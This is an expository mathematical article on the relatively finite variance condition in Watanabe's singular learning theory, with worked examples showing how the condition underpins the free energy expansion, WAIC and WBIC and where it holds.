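# The relatively finite variance condition in Watanabe's singular learning theory

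## What the condition says and which results assume it

Singular learning theory describes how Bayesian inference behaves on large samples when many different parameters of a model give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models. Sumio Watanabe began developing it at the end of the 1990s, using tools from algebraic geometry. Its central formulas give the large-sample behaviour of a quantity used to compare models and of a measure of prediction error. The formulas can apply even if the model does not contain the distribution that generated the data, but they require a property that Watanabe calls relatively finite variance. This property limits how noisy the comparison between a parameter and the best parameter may be when the two are almost equally good. Most papers mention it in a single line, although it can determine whether the formulas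 apply to a model that only approximates the truth.

### The Bayesian setting

Data points X₁, …, X_n come independently from an unknown true distribution q(x). A statistician chooses a model p(x|w), which is a family of distributions with one member for each parameter w in a compact (closed and bounded) set W of d-dimensional vectors. The statistician also chooses a prior φ(w), a probability density on W. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w) times the product of p(X₁|w), …, p(X_n|w). Averaging p(x|w) over the posterior gives the predictive distribution for a new data point.

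The average loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) under q, and the empirical loss L_n(w) is the mean of the same quantity over the sample. The parameters that minimize L(w) form the optimal set W0, and w0 is any one of them. W0 can be a single point, or a curve or a surface that crosses itself. The excess loss K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) is zero on W0 and positive everywhere else.

Two distinctions matter throughout the theory, and both depend on the truth and the model together. The truth is realizable if some parameter reproduces q exactly, and unrealizable otherwise. In the realizable case, K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p(x|w), the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the unrealizable case, K(w) is that divergence minus its smallest value. The pair is regular if W0 is a single point in the interior of W and the matrix of second derivatives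 of L there (the Hessian) is positive definite, so that the loss is bowl-shaped around its minimum. Otherwise the pair is singular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the rule of thumb that models with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules are singular.

The theory's two main quantities are the free energy F_n and the generalization loss G_n. F_n is minus the log of the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model and prior together assign to the observed sample. A lower F_n means the model and prior explain the data better. G_n is the expected log loss of the predictive distribution on a new data point from q.

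### The inequality and its meaning

To compare w with an optimal parameter on a single data point x, take the log density ratio

f(x,w) = log ( p(x|w0) / p(x|w) ).

It is positive where w0 gives x the higher density and negative where w does. Its expected value under q is the excess loss K(w). The model has relatively finite variance if there is a constant C such that

E[f(X,w)²] ≤ C · E[f(X,w)] for every w in W and every w0 in W0,

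with both expected values under q. As w approaches the optimal set, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the left-hand side must go to zero at least as fast. In words: the noise in the comparison between w and the best parameter must shrink as fast as the excess loss does.

"Noise" here means variance. The second moment E[f²] equals the variance of f plus K(w)². Since K is bounded on a compact set, K² is at most a constant times K, so we can write the condition with the variance in place of the second moment, using a different C.

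This rate matters when f is summed over a sample of n data points. The sum has mean nK(w) and standard deviation √(n·Var(f)), which is at most √(C·nK(w)) under the condition. Once nK(w) is much larger than C, the mean exceeds the noise and the sample is enough to distinguish w from w0. The parameters that remain plausible are then those with an excess loss of order 1/n. If the variance shrank only like √K, the mean would overtake the noise at an excess loss of order n^(−2/3), which for a million data points is one ten-thousandth instead of one millionth, and noise would dominate the posterior over a much wider region.

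Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, works out a simple case in which the true distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is normal with unknown mean a and variance 1. Then f(x,a) = a²/2 − ax, so E[f] = a²/2 and E[f²] = a² + a⁴/4. The ratio E[f²]/E[f] is 2 + a²/2, so if a ranges between −1 and 1, the condition holds with C = 2.5. Near the optimum a = 0, the standard deviation of f on a single data point is |a|, which is much larger than its mean of a²/2. The condition still holds because it compares the mean with the variance, and both are of order a².

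The condition concerns the size of the variance of f relative to the excess loss, which itself goes to zero. Finite variance alone is not enough, although the name can suggest otherwise. If a model has finitely many outcomes, each with probability at least η > 0 under every parameter, then f stays between log η and −log η, and all its moments are finite. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, work with models of this kind and still have to list relatively finite variance as a separate hypothesis.

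### The learning coefficient and the multiplicity

Watanabe's formulas contain two numbers that describe how much of the parameter space is nearly optimal. Write Vol(ε) for the prior probability of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε. As Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives, this volume shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that a large share of the prior lies on parameters that are almost as good as the best. An equivalent definition uses the zeta function ζ(z), the integral of K(w)^z over the prior: its largest pole lies at −λ and has order m.

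In *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, Takio and Suzuki (2025) put a uniform prior between −1 and 1 on the mean a of the normal model above and obtain λ = 1/2 from the zeta function. The prior volume also gives this value. K(a) = a²/2 is below ε when |a| is below √(2ε), and the prior probability of that interval is √(2ε). This is proportional to ε^(1/2) with no logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

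The mean can instead be written as a product ab of two parameters, each uniform between −1 and 1. The family of distributions is the same as before, and C = 2.5 still works, because f depends on the parameters only through the mean. But the optimal set now consists of the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin, and K = a²b²/2. With δ = √(2ε), the volume is δ(1 + log(1/δ)). The exponent of ε is still 1/2, but the volume now has a logarithmic factor, so m = 2. In a regular model with two parameters, such as a round Gaussian in the plane with unknown centre (a, b), the near-optimal set is a small disc with volume πε/2, so λ = 1. At ε = 0.00005, the near-optimal set takes up 1 percent of the prior in the one-parameter model, 5.6 percent in the product model and 0.008 percent in the regular two-parameter model.

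A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1, provided that the prior is positive at w0. Singular models usually have a smaller λ. For example, Takio and Suzuki report that a mixture of two unit-variance Gaussians, with three free parameters, has λ = 3/4 when the data come from a single standard Gaussian. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

### The results that rest on the condition

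The free energy has the expansion

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

where O_p(1) stands for a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. For the generalization loss, averaged over samples,

E[G_n] = L(w0) + λ/n + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) stands for a term that vanishes faster than 1/n.

A rough calculation makes the first formula plausible. Dividing the marginal likelihood by exp(−nL_n(w0)) leaves the prior average of exp(−n(L_n(w) − L_n(w0))). If the sample excess loss L_n(w) − L_n(w0) stays close enough to K(w), this integrand is of order one where K(w) is below about 1/n and negligible elsewhere, so the integral is about Vol(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Its negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n. The variance condition supports the assumption that the sample excess loss stays close to K(w). Where K(w) = 1/n, the log density ratio summed over the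 n observations has mean 1, and the condition keeps its standard deviation to at most √C.

For the product model with n = 1,000, the two logarithmic terms add up to about 1.5, compared with 6.9 for a regular model with two parameters. Bayesian model comparison therefore penalizes the singular model far less than a regular model with the same number of parameters.

The expected generalization loss at sample size n exactly equals the expected free energy at n + 1 minus that at n. The two formulas are consistent with this identity, since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n and the log log term contributes less. This consistency doesn't prove the generalization loss formula, because a bounded remainder in the free energy could change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. Watanabe derives the generalization loss formula separately.

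In the 2012 paper Watanabe states the hypotheses of the free energy theorem as four "fundamental conditions":

- W is compact, has a non-empty interior, and has a boundary that finitely many analytic functions describe.
- The prior is the product of a non-negative analytic function and a positive smooth one.
- The log density ratio depends analytically on w and has a finite sixth moment under q.
- The inequality E[f] ≥ c E[f²] holds for some c > 0 near the optimal set. This is relatively finite variance with c = 1/C.

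Troiani and Murfet give a slightly different list for finite outcome spaces, where a second moment is enough. They also require the prior to put some weight on parameters that are nearly but not exactly optimal, since otherwise the pole that defines λ does not exist. The statistician can control the first two requirements, but the fourth depends on where q lies relative to the model, and q is unknown.

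Several practical tools also rely on the condition. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the generalization loss without knowledge of q or λ by adding to the training loss a correction computed from the posterior variance of the log likelihood. In *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2010) assumes the inequality to prove that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree asymptotically even in singular models. Under the same assumption, the generalization error and the cross-validation error, each measured from its own baseline, sum to 2λ/n plus a remainder of smaller order. The 2012 paper introduces a companion criterion, WBIC, which matches the free energy up to its log n term and needs only one run of posterior sampling at a raised temperature. Takio and Suzuki's estimator of λ builds on WBIC.

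A result in algorithmic information theory also relies on the condition. Troiani and Murfet study the Solomonoff distribution, which weights every string of bits by the lengths of the programs that produce it. They prove that the negative log of this weight, for data from q, is at most nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded term. Their proof gets λ from Watanabe's free energy theorem, which has relatively finite variance among its hypotheses.

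### Which pairs of truth and model satisfy it

The condition can fail only near the optimal set. Outside any neighbourhood of that set, K(w) is bounded below by a positive number and E[f²] is bounded above, so the inequality holds there for a large enough C. Watanabe's papers of 2010 and 2012 therefore state the inequality only for parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, while the 2022 review states it for all of W. The two versions are equivalent when W is compact and E[f²] is continuous in w.

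Realizability implies the condition if the log density ratio f is continuous in w and an integrability requirement keeps rare data points with very large |f| from dominating the second moment. The integrability requirement holds automatically on a finite outcome space. Regularity also implies the condition, whether or not the truth is realizable, as long as L(w) and E[f²] have continuous second derivatives, because near w0 the second moment then grows at most quadratically and the excess loss at least quadratically.

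The condition implies that the best distribution is essentially unique, meaning that all optimal parameters give the same distribution, even if there are infinitely many of them. If w is optimal, then K(w) = 0, so the inequality gives E[f²] = 0. A square with expected value zero is zero almost everywhere, so p(x|w) = p(x|w0) for all x outside a set to which q gives probability zero. Therefore f does not depend on which w0 one picks. Published definitions differ slightly in that Takio and Suzuki let the constant vary with the optimal parameter, but this difference does not matter because one constant works for all optimal parameters once they give the same f.

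The converse is false. Another Gaussian example in Watanabe's first 2010 paper has a single optimal parameter but violates the inequality.

The assumption is therefore in doubt only for pairs that are both unrealizable and singular. Watanabe's wording about these pairs has shifted slightly. The cross-validation paper says the assumption holds in some of these cases and fails in others, while the 2012 paper and the 2022 review say it is not satisfied in general. The statements are compatible, but the later ones leave it to anyone who wants to use the formulas to show that the assumption holds.

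Work on neural networks tends to pass over this. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states the free energy formula under "a few mild conditions" and cites a chapter of Watanabe's 2009 monograph for them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the condition "a mild variance bound". That description is fair when the truth is realizable. But according to Watanabe in 2012, the free energy results were extended to unrealizable truths only in 2010, after the monograph. A network trained on real data is singular and almost certainly cannot reproduce its data distribution exactly, so the bound is a substantive assumption in that case.

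### From "renormalizable" to the present form

While singular learning theory dealt with realizable truths, it had no need to state the condition, which then came for free. The need arose when Watanabe turned to the unrealizable and singular case in 2010. The first version has a different name and a different look. In the paper on asymptotic learning curves, Watanabe assumes from the start that all optimal parameters share one distribution p0, and calls the pair of truth and model renormalizable if there are constants A > 0 and ε > 0 such that

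L(w) − L(w0) ≥ A · D(p0‖p_w) whenever D(p0‖p_w) ≤ ε,

where p_w is short for p(x|w) and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the model distribution moves away from the best one, the loss must rise at a proportional rate. The name comes from physics, where a system is renormalizable if some rescaling brings out a universal law. Here the rescaled object is the posterior, and the universal law is the set of learning curves governed by λ.

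This definition implies a bound on the second moment of f. Because p0 and p_w both integrate to one, D(p0‖p_w) is the average of f + e^(−f) − 1 under p0. For small f, this expression is at least a constant B times f², so the excess loss is at least AB times the average of f² under p0.

The present inequality, with its average under q, appeared as an unnamed assumption in the cross-validation paper that same year, and again in 2012. Watanabe's 2018 textbook, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, and the 2022 review use it under the name relatively finite variance. Watanabe (2024) does too, in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, and remarks that the free energy behaves differently where the inequality fails. The textbook's version requires the inequality at every optimal parameter, so the uniqueness of p0 follows from it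 and need not be assumed separately.

In the realizable case p0 and q coincide, and so do the two averages. Otherwise, moving from one form to the other needs an argument, which the first 2010 paper omits. It treats the variance of f under q as proportional to D(p0‖p_w) near the optimum. To get from the 2010 form to the present one, the average of f² under q must be at most a constant times its average under p0. A bounded ratio q(x)/p0(x), together with control over large values of f, is enough for that. The control is needed because the lower bound Bf² holds only while f stays bounded. The converse needs a bounded ratio p0(x)/q(x) and a lower bound on f. For finitely many outcomes, all with positive probability under q and with model probabilities bounded away from zero, these requirements hold and the two forms are equivalent. For two Gaussians with different means, the density ratio is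 unbounded, so one has to compute both second moments and compare them directly.

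## How the condition enters the proof

Either form of the condition lets Watanabe divide the log density ratio by the square root of the excess loss in his proof. Both quantities go to zero near the optimal set, and without the division nothing controls the noise there. Much of the remaining proof is geometry and does not involve the noise.

A small regression model can accompany the proof from start to finish. Let x be standard normal and let the model be y = abx + noise, with standard normal noise and with a and b each uniform between −1 and 1. In truth y is pure noise, so the optimal set consists of the same two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0, as in the product model. A data point is now a pair (x, y), and

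f = ab(abx²/2 − xy),

K = a²b²/2,

E[f²] = a²b² + (3/4)a⁴b⁴ = 2K + 3K².

Since K is at most 1/2, the condition holds with C = 3.5. This f is half the difference between two squared errors, as is usual under Gaussian noise. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) checks Watanabe's hypotheses for Gaussian models of this kind whose mean is a polynomial in the parameters.

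All second derivatives of K are zero at the origin, so a quadratic approximation cannot describe how K behaves nearby. *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) finds the same product shape in a standard model of test answers. The Fisher information matrix does not capture this shape because it contains only the second-order part of the divergence.

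### The noise is 0/0 on the optimal set

Write K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0) for the empirical excess loss, which is the average of f over the sample. Its expected value is K(w). In the 2022 review, Watanabe splits it into this mean and a noise term:

K_n(w) = K(w) − √K(w) · ξ_n(w)/√n,

ξ_n(w) = (1/√n) Σ (K(w) − f(X_i,w)) / √K(w).

Where K(w) > 0, this is only algebra, and ξ_n has mean zero and variance Var(f)/K, which is less than C by the condition. But on the optimal set, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and the limit can depend on the direction of approach.

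In the regression model,

ξ_n = √2 · sign(ab) · (1/√n) Σ [x_i y_i + ab(1 − x_i²)/2].

Let S be the sum of the x_i y_i divided by √n, which is approximately standard normal for large n. As a parameter approaches the line a = 0, ξ_n tends to √2·S from the side where ab is positive and to −√2·S from the other side. The condition holds in this model and the noise stays bounded, but ξ_n has no value on the line. The condition alone is therefore not enough for Watanabe, who wants ξ_n to converge at all parameters at once to a Gaussian process, a random function with jointly normal values. For that he needs a function that varies smoothly across the optimal set.

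Part of the proof works without dividing by √K. The product η_n = √K · ξ_n has no denominator, and it converges to a Gaussian process on the original parameter space. Watanabe's 2012 paper uses this to discard every parameter whose excess loss K exceeds n^(−r), for any r below 1/2. For such parameters the total excess loss nK is at least n^(1−r), while the noise √n·η_n is only of order √n. At n = 10,000 this argument confines the posterior to excess losses below about 0.01. The free energy formula needs a bound of order 1/n, which is 0.0001 here, so the proof needs the condition to handle excess losses between these two values.

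### Resolution of singularities

The next step concerns K and the prior only. In 1964 the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable changes of coordinates can untangle the zero set of any analytic function. Applied to K, the theorem gives new coordinates u and an analytic map w = g(u) such that, in each of finitely many coordinate patches,

K(g(u)) = u^(2k) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d),

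φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the map stretches volume. The function b(u) is positive, and the exponents are non-negative integers. The map is one-to-one away from the optimal set. In the coordinates u, the optimal set becomes a union of coordinate planes, whatever its original shape.

The regression model hardly needs the theorem. With a = √2·u₁ and b = u₂, K is u₁²u₂², and the Jacobian is constant. A less trivial case is a small neural network in Watanabe's 2012 paper, with three parameters and

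K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

Four coordinate patches resolve the singularities of K. In one of them, a = u₁, b = u₂ and c = u₁u₂(u₂u₃ − 1). Then ab + c = u₁u₂²u₃, and K becomes u₁²u₂⁴(1 + u₃²). The factor 1 + u₃² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponents. The Jacobian is |u₁u₂²|.

From such exponents one can read off the learning coefficient. Suppose that K depends on a single coordinate as u^(2k) and that the prior density there is proportional to |u|^h. Then K is below ε when |u| is below ε^(1/(2k)), and the prior weight of that interval is proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several coordinates, the smallest of these exponents dominates, and ties produce the logarithms:

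λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and patches,

m = the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it.

For the regression model, both coordinates give 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as in the product model, which has the same K. For the small network, the patch above gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 from u₁ and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 from u₂. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4, which is half the regular value of 3/2 for three parameters, and m = 1. Different resolutions of the same K may have different exponents, but they all give the same λ and m.

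So far the proof has used only K, the mean of f, and not the individual values of f. Troiani and Murfet therefore define λ and m before they introduce relatively finite variance, and Suzuki and colleagues define both numbers using only K and the Jacobian.

### Why f is divisible by u^k

In the new coordinates the condition reads

E[f(X,g(u))²] ≤ C · u^(2k).

Pick a coordinate with a positive exponent, say u₁, hold the others fixed at nonzero values, and expand f in powers of u₁. Let the first term that does not vanish be c(x)·u₁^j. For small u₁ the second moment of f then behaves like E[c(X)²]·u₁^(2j). But the right-hand side of the inequality is of order u₁^(2k₁), so j cannot be smaller than k₁. Every term of the expansion therefore contains the factor u₁^(k₁). The same argument works for each of the other coordinates, and the result is

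f(x,g(u)) = a(x,u) · u^k,

where a(x,u) is analytic in u. (Watanabe's a(x,u), always written with its arguments here, has nothing to do with the parameter a of the regression model.)

The proof needs a bound on the second moment of f because the mean is not enough. We already know that E[f] = u^(2k), which has twice the required power of u, but this only implies that the lower-order terms of f average to zero over the data. They can still be positive at some data points and negative at others. Squares cannot cancel, so a bound on the second moment rules out the lower-order terms for almost every x.

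The converse also holds. If f = a(x,u)·u^k, then E[f²] = E[a(X,u)²]·K, and the first factor is bounded because the parameter set is compact. So for an analytic f and a resolution of K, relatively finite variance is equivalent to divisibility by u^k, and the smallest valid constant C is the maximum of E[a(X,u)²]. If the truth is realizable, E[a(X,u)²] equals 2 everywhere on the optimal set. The regression model agrees with this, since its ratio E[f²]/K = 2 + 3K tends to 2 as K approaches 0. In his first 2010 paper, Watanabe starts the divisibility argument from the renormalizable form of the condition and notes that the existence of a(x,u) depends on both that condition and the resolution theorem.

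After the division the noise term has no denominator. The mean of a(X,u) is u^k, so

ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ (u^k − a(X_i,u)),

K_n(g(u)) = u^(2k) − u^k · ξ_n(u)/√n.

In the regression model, a(x,u) = √2·(abx²/2 − xy), and ξ_n equals √2·S on both lines, whichever side they are approached from. The jump disappears because u^k, unlike √K, can be negative and now has the same sign as ab.

The new ξ_n is a normalized sum of independent smooth functions on a compact set. It converges to a Gaussian process uniformly in u, and its largest absolute value stays bounded in probability. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) derives the same factorization for misspecified models, again from renormalizability. It also shows that, almost surely, the largest value of the noise after t observations is at most a constant times √(2 log log t).

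### From the standard form to λ log n

The free energy formula comes from the prior average of exp(−nK_n(w)), which in the new coordinates is a sum over the patches of

∫ exp(−n·u^(2k) + √n·u^k·ξ_n(u)) b(u) |u^h| du.

Now sort the parameters by t = n·u^(2k), the expected total excess loss over the whole sample. Up to the sign of u^k, the exponent becomes −t + √t·ξ_n(u), in which n no longer appears except through ξ_n. The volume law supplies the amount of prior between t and t + dt, which is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1)·t^(λ−1)dt. Together they give, to leading order,

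n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) × ∫∫ t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t·ξ_n(u)) dt du*,

where du* stands for a measure concentrated on the optimal set. The double integral is random, but its distribution settles down as n grows. Taking minus the logarithm gives λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a bounded random term.

Resolution of singularities gives the factor in front of the integral. The variance condition ensures that the noise enters as √t·ξ_n(u) with a bounded ξ_n, so the noise can change the constant term but not the coefficient of log n.

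For the regression model one can do the integral almost by hand, because the likelihood depends only on the product s = ab, whose prior density is ½ log(1/|s|). For large n,

F_n − nL_n(w0) ≈ ½ log n − log log n − S²/2 + 0.47.

The noise lowers the free energy by S²/2, which is one half on average at any sample size.

At n = 10,000 the two growing terms are 4.6 and −2.2, so the penalty is 2.4. For a regular model with two parameters it is 9.2. The difference of 6.8 is a factor of about 900 in marginal likelihood. These figures leave out the constants, which are not negligible at this sample size. Suppose the regular model is a regression on two independent standard normal inputs, with the same uniform priors. With the noise set to zero, the integrals give 2.7 for the singular model and 8.8 for the regular one, and the factor falls to about 400.

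Convergence is also slow. Again without noise, the free energy of the singular model grows by 0.40 per unit of log n at n = 10,000 and by 0.43 at n = 1,000,000, still well below λ = 0.5. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) likewise describes convergence in a toy model of multiplicity 2 as logarithmically slow. A measured slope below λ is therefore not by itself evidence that the variance condition has failed.

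Suppose now that the relatively finite variance condition fails. K is still analytic, the resolution still exists, and λ and m are still well defined. But f contains a term of lower order than u^k, ξ_n grows without bound near the optimal set, and t is no longer the right scale for sorting parameters. The learning coefficient still describes how much of the prior is nearly optimal, but the posterior need not concentrate at the rate implied by this volume. In Watanabe's Gaussian example with a single optimal parameter, the volume gives λ = 1/4, but the expected generalization loss differs from L(w0) by a term of order n^(−2/3) instead of 1/n.

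### Generalization loss and the singular fluctuation

The formula for the generalization loss rests on the same standard form. Under the posterior t is of order one, so the excess loss K = t/n is of order 1/n. The log density ratio at a single data point is a(x,u)·√t/√n, again up to sign, and therefore of order 1/√n. This makes f small enough for a Taylor expansion of the predictive loss:

G_n = L(w0) + E_X[posterior mean of f] − ½ E_X[posterior variance of f] + smaller terms.

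The posterior mean contributes ⟨t⟩/n, where angle brackets denote a posterior average in the limit. Integration by parts in t turns ⟨t⟩ into λ + ½⟨√t·ξ_n⟩. A second integration by parts, this time over the Gaussian process, shows that the expected value of ½⟨√t·ξ_n⟩ tends to a constant ν, which Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation. The variance term has expected value −ν/n, so the two contributions of ν cancel and λ/n remains.

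Intuitively, noise draws the posterior towards parameters that happen to fit the sample, which raises the expected loss on new data by ν/n. Averaging the predictions over the posterior lowers it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. They do not cancel in the training loss, whose expected value is L(w0) + (λ − 2ν)/n.

In the regression model, ν is 1/2. The expected excess loss is about 1/n for a parameter drawn from the posterior and 1/(2n) for the predictive distribution, and the training loss is 1/(2n) below L(w0). Regular models that contain the true distribution also have ν = λ = d/2, but in general ν and λ differ.

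### How WAIC and WBIC depend on the condition

WAIC adds V_n/n to the training loss, where V_n is the sum over the data points of the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w). The expected value of V_n converges to 2ν, so on average this correction makes up for the missing 2ν/n. Without the division by u^k, V_n is not guaranteed to converge. In the cross-validation paper, Watanabe warns that the errors may behave differently if the inequality fails. The proof doesn't cover that case, but this doesn't mean that WAIC gives a wrong answer there.

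The same paper contains an experiment with a network of three tanh units and 18 parameters, fitted to data from a network with one unit. Over 100 samples of 200 points each, the generalization error averaged 0.0264 and its WAIC estimate averaged 0.0278. A regular model with 18 parameters would have an error of 0.045. Watanabe estimates λ at 5.6 and ν at 7.9, while both would be 9 in the regular case. The generalization error and the cross-validation error had a correlation of −0.85, and their sum varied less than either one, as the theory predicts for two errors that add up to nearly 2λ/n. But the larger network can represent the smaller one exactly, so the condition holds by construction and the experiment doesn't test what happens when it fails.

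WBIC is the posterior average of nL_n(w) with the likelihood raised to the power β = 1/log n, so its proof uses the standard form at a different temperature. With t = nβ·u^(2k), the exponent becomes −t + √(βt)·ξ_n(u). Since β goes to zero, the noise term in the exponent also goes to zero as long as ξ_n is bounded, which the variance condition guarantees. The average of nK_n is then λ/β = λ log n, with a random error of order at most √(log n). In the regression model, the contributions of positive and negative u^k cancel, so this error is bounded.

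In the regression model without noise, at n = 10,000, WBIC exceeds nL_n(w0) by about 3.5, while the free energy exceeds it by 2.7. These amounts differ because they match only in the log n term.

The two criteria normally require two separate runs of posterior sampling. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, show how to obtain the expected value of one from the other:

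n·E[WAIC] = E[WBIC] − λ(log n − 1) + ν(1/log n) + o(1),

where ν(1/log n) is the singular fluctuation at the WBIC temperature. In practice one has to estimate λ as well, and the error bound for the resulting formula then grows like √(log n), which for large n exceeds the contribution of λ to n·E[WAIC]. Hayashi and colleagues stress that they do not assume a realizable truth. They do, however, list the variance condition among their hypotheses, so their equation covers unrealizable truths only where it holds. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026), which uses WBIC to choose between causal graphs, makes its expansion subject to the same fundamental conditions.

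## Models that contain the truth, and regular models

The variance condition holds if the model contains the truth or if its optimum is regular, subject to some technical requirements. The reasons differ between the two cases. Watanabe gives each case one sentence in the 2022 review. In the cross-validation paper, he limits the claim to "ordinary learning problems", and some limit of this kind is necessary.

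### Why realizability gives the condition

If the truth is realizable, the best distribution p0 is q itself, so f = log(q/p) and q·e^(−f) = p(x|w). The average of e^(−f) under q is then the total probability of p(x|w), which is 1. (If the model puts some probability where q has none, the average is below 1, and the bound only improves.) Adding e^(−f) − 1 to f therefore leaves its mean unchanged:

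K(w) = E[f] = E[f + e^(−f) − 1].

The function f can be positive or negative, but f + e^(−f) − 1 is never negative, so its values at different data points cannot cancel. For small f it is about f²/2, so K is about half of E[f²]. Watanabe used the same expression for the renormalizable form of the condition, with the average under p0. If the truth is unrealizable, the average of e^(−f) under q can exceed 1. K is then smaller than the mean of f + e^(−f) − 1, and may be only a tiny fraction of it, so the argument fails.

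For larger f we need to know how (t + e^(−t) − 1)/t² depends on t. It decreases as t increases: it is above 1/2 for negative t, equals 1/2 in the limit t = 0, and is about 1/t for large positive t. Very negative values of f, at data points to which the model gives far more density than the truth does, are therefore harmless. Only large positive values can cause trouble. If f never exceeds some number M, then

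E[f²] ≤ C·K(w) with C = M²/(M + e^(−M) − 1).

This constant is 2.7 for M = 1, 6.2 for M = 5 and 11.1 for M = 10, and it is roughly M + 1 for large M. For example, if a model has finitely many outcomes, each with probability at least 0.001 under every parameter, then f is at most log 1000, or about 6.9, and C = 8.1 is enough.

### What the proof needs when f is large

Realizability does not guarantee relatively finite variance when f has no upper bound. Suppose the outcomes 0, 1, 2, … have true probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Let the j-th distribution in the model agree with the truth, except that it makes outcome j less likely by a factor of e^j and gives the lost probability to outcome 0. These distributions converge to the truth as j grows. The excess loss is about (j − 1)·q(j) and the second moment is about j²·q(j). The second moment divided by the excess loss is therefore about j + 1,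 so no constant C bounds it for all j. Nearly all of E[f²] comes from outcome j, which a sample will rarely contain when j is large.

These distributions can be joined into a family that is continuous in a single parameter w between 0 and 1, with the j-th distribution at w = 1/j and the truth at w = 0. The parameter set is then compact, and the largest |f| has finite moments of every order. So compactness, continuity and finite moments together do not imply the condition. The condition does follow if we also require that, for some M, the data points with f above M contribute to E[f²] at most a fixed multiple of what the others contribute. The bound for f ≤ M then carries over with a larger constant.

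Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, instead assumes that f is analytic in w and that two quantities are finite. The first is the sixth moment under q of M(x), the largest |f(x,w)| over a neighbourhood of W. The second is the integral of M(x)²Q(x), where Q(x) is the largest density p(x|w) among parameters with K(w) below some fixed positive level.

Near the optimal set, along one of the resolved coordinates u, an analytic f behaves like c(x)·u^j for some whole number j. After division by u^(2j), the second moment of f tends to E[c²] and the excess loss K tends to E[c²]/2, so their ratio tends to 2. This is why E[a(X,u)²] equals 2 on the optimal set in the realizable case. The limit for K requires the bound on M²Q. The expression f + e^(−f) − 1 is f²/2 times a weighted average of e^(−sf) over s between 0 and 1, and q·e^(−sf) = q^(1−s)·p^s never exceeds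 the larger of q and p. Q is at least as large as both, so the bound on M²Q prevents rare data points from changing the limit.

This argument does not apply to the family with outcomes 0, 1, 2, … because that family is not analytic. The probability of outcome j changes only when w is near 1/j, and an analytic function cannot be constant on one interval and vary on another.

Compactness of W settles the inequality away from the optimal set, and Watanabe gives a more general reason for assuming it. Suppose the regression curve is a·sin(bx) and the optimal set includes the line a = 0. If b is unbounded, the curve can oscillate fast enough to fit the noise in any sample, and a maximum likelihood estimate never exists.

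### Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise f has no upper bound, but one can compute the constant exactly. The appendix of *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* does this for polynomial networks, whose activation functions are powers. Such a network computes a polynomial, and the data are the coefficients of this polynomial plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. There is no random input. Let δ(w) be the difference between the coefficients for w and the true ones, and let ε be a vector of standard normal variables. Then

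f = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) − ⟨ε, δ⟩/σ,

K = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²),

E[f²] = ‖δ‖²/σ² + ‖δ‖⁴/(4σ⁴) = K(2 + K).

If m is the largest value of ‖δ‖ on the parameter set, the condition holds with C = 2 + m²/(2σ²). The constant 2.5 for a normal model with mean between −1 and 1 comes from setting m = σ = 1. If m is ten times σ, then C = 52. On an unbounded parameter set m can be infinite, in which case no finite C works.

The same calculation works for regression with random inputs, one input at a time. If K_x is the excess loss at input x, then

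E[f²] = 2K + E[K_x²].

In the model y = abx + noise, the last term is 3K². If the network's output stays within m of the true output at every input, the last term is at most K·m²/(2σ²), which gives the same C as before. This step uses bounded inputs and weights but not analyticity. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which return zero for negative inputs and are not analytic, therefore also satisfy the inequality when the truth is realizable, although they violate another of Watanabe's hypotheses.

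### Students, teachers and known learning coefficients

A common kind of experiment falls under these calculations. Researchers fix the weights of one network, the teacher, and use it to generate labels for another network, the student. The truth is realizable by construction if three things hold:

- The student's architecture can reproduce the teacher.
- The student's parameter set includes weights that do so.
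- The labels contain the noise that the student model assumes.

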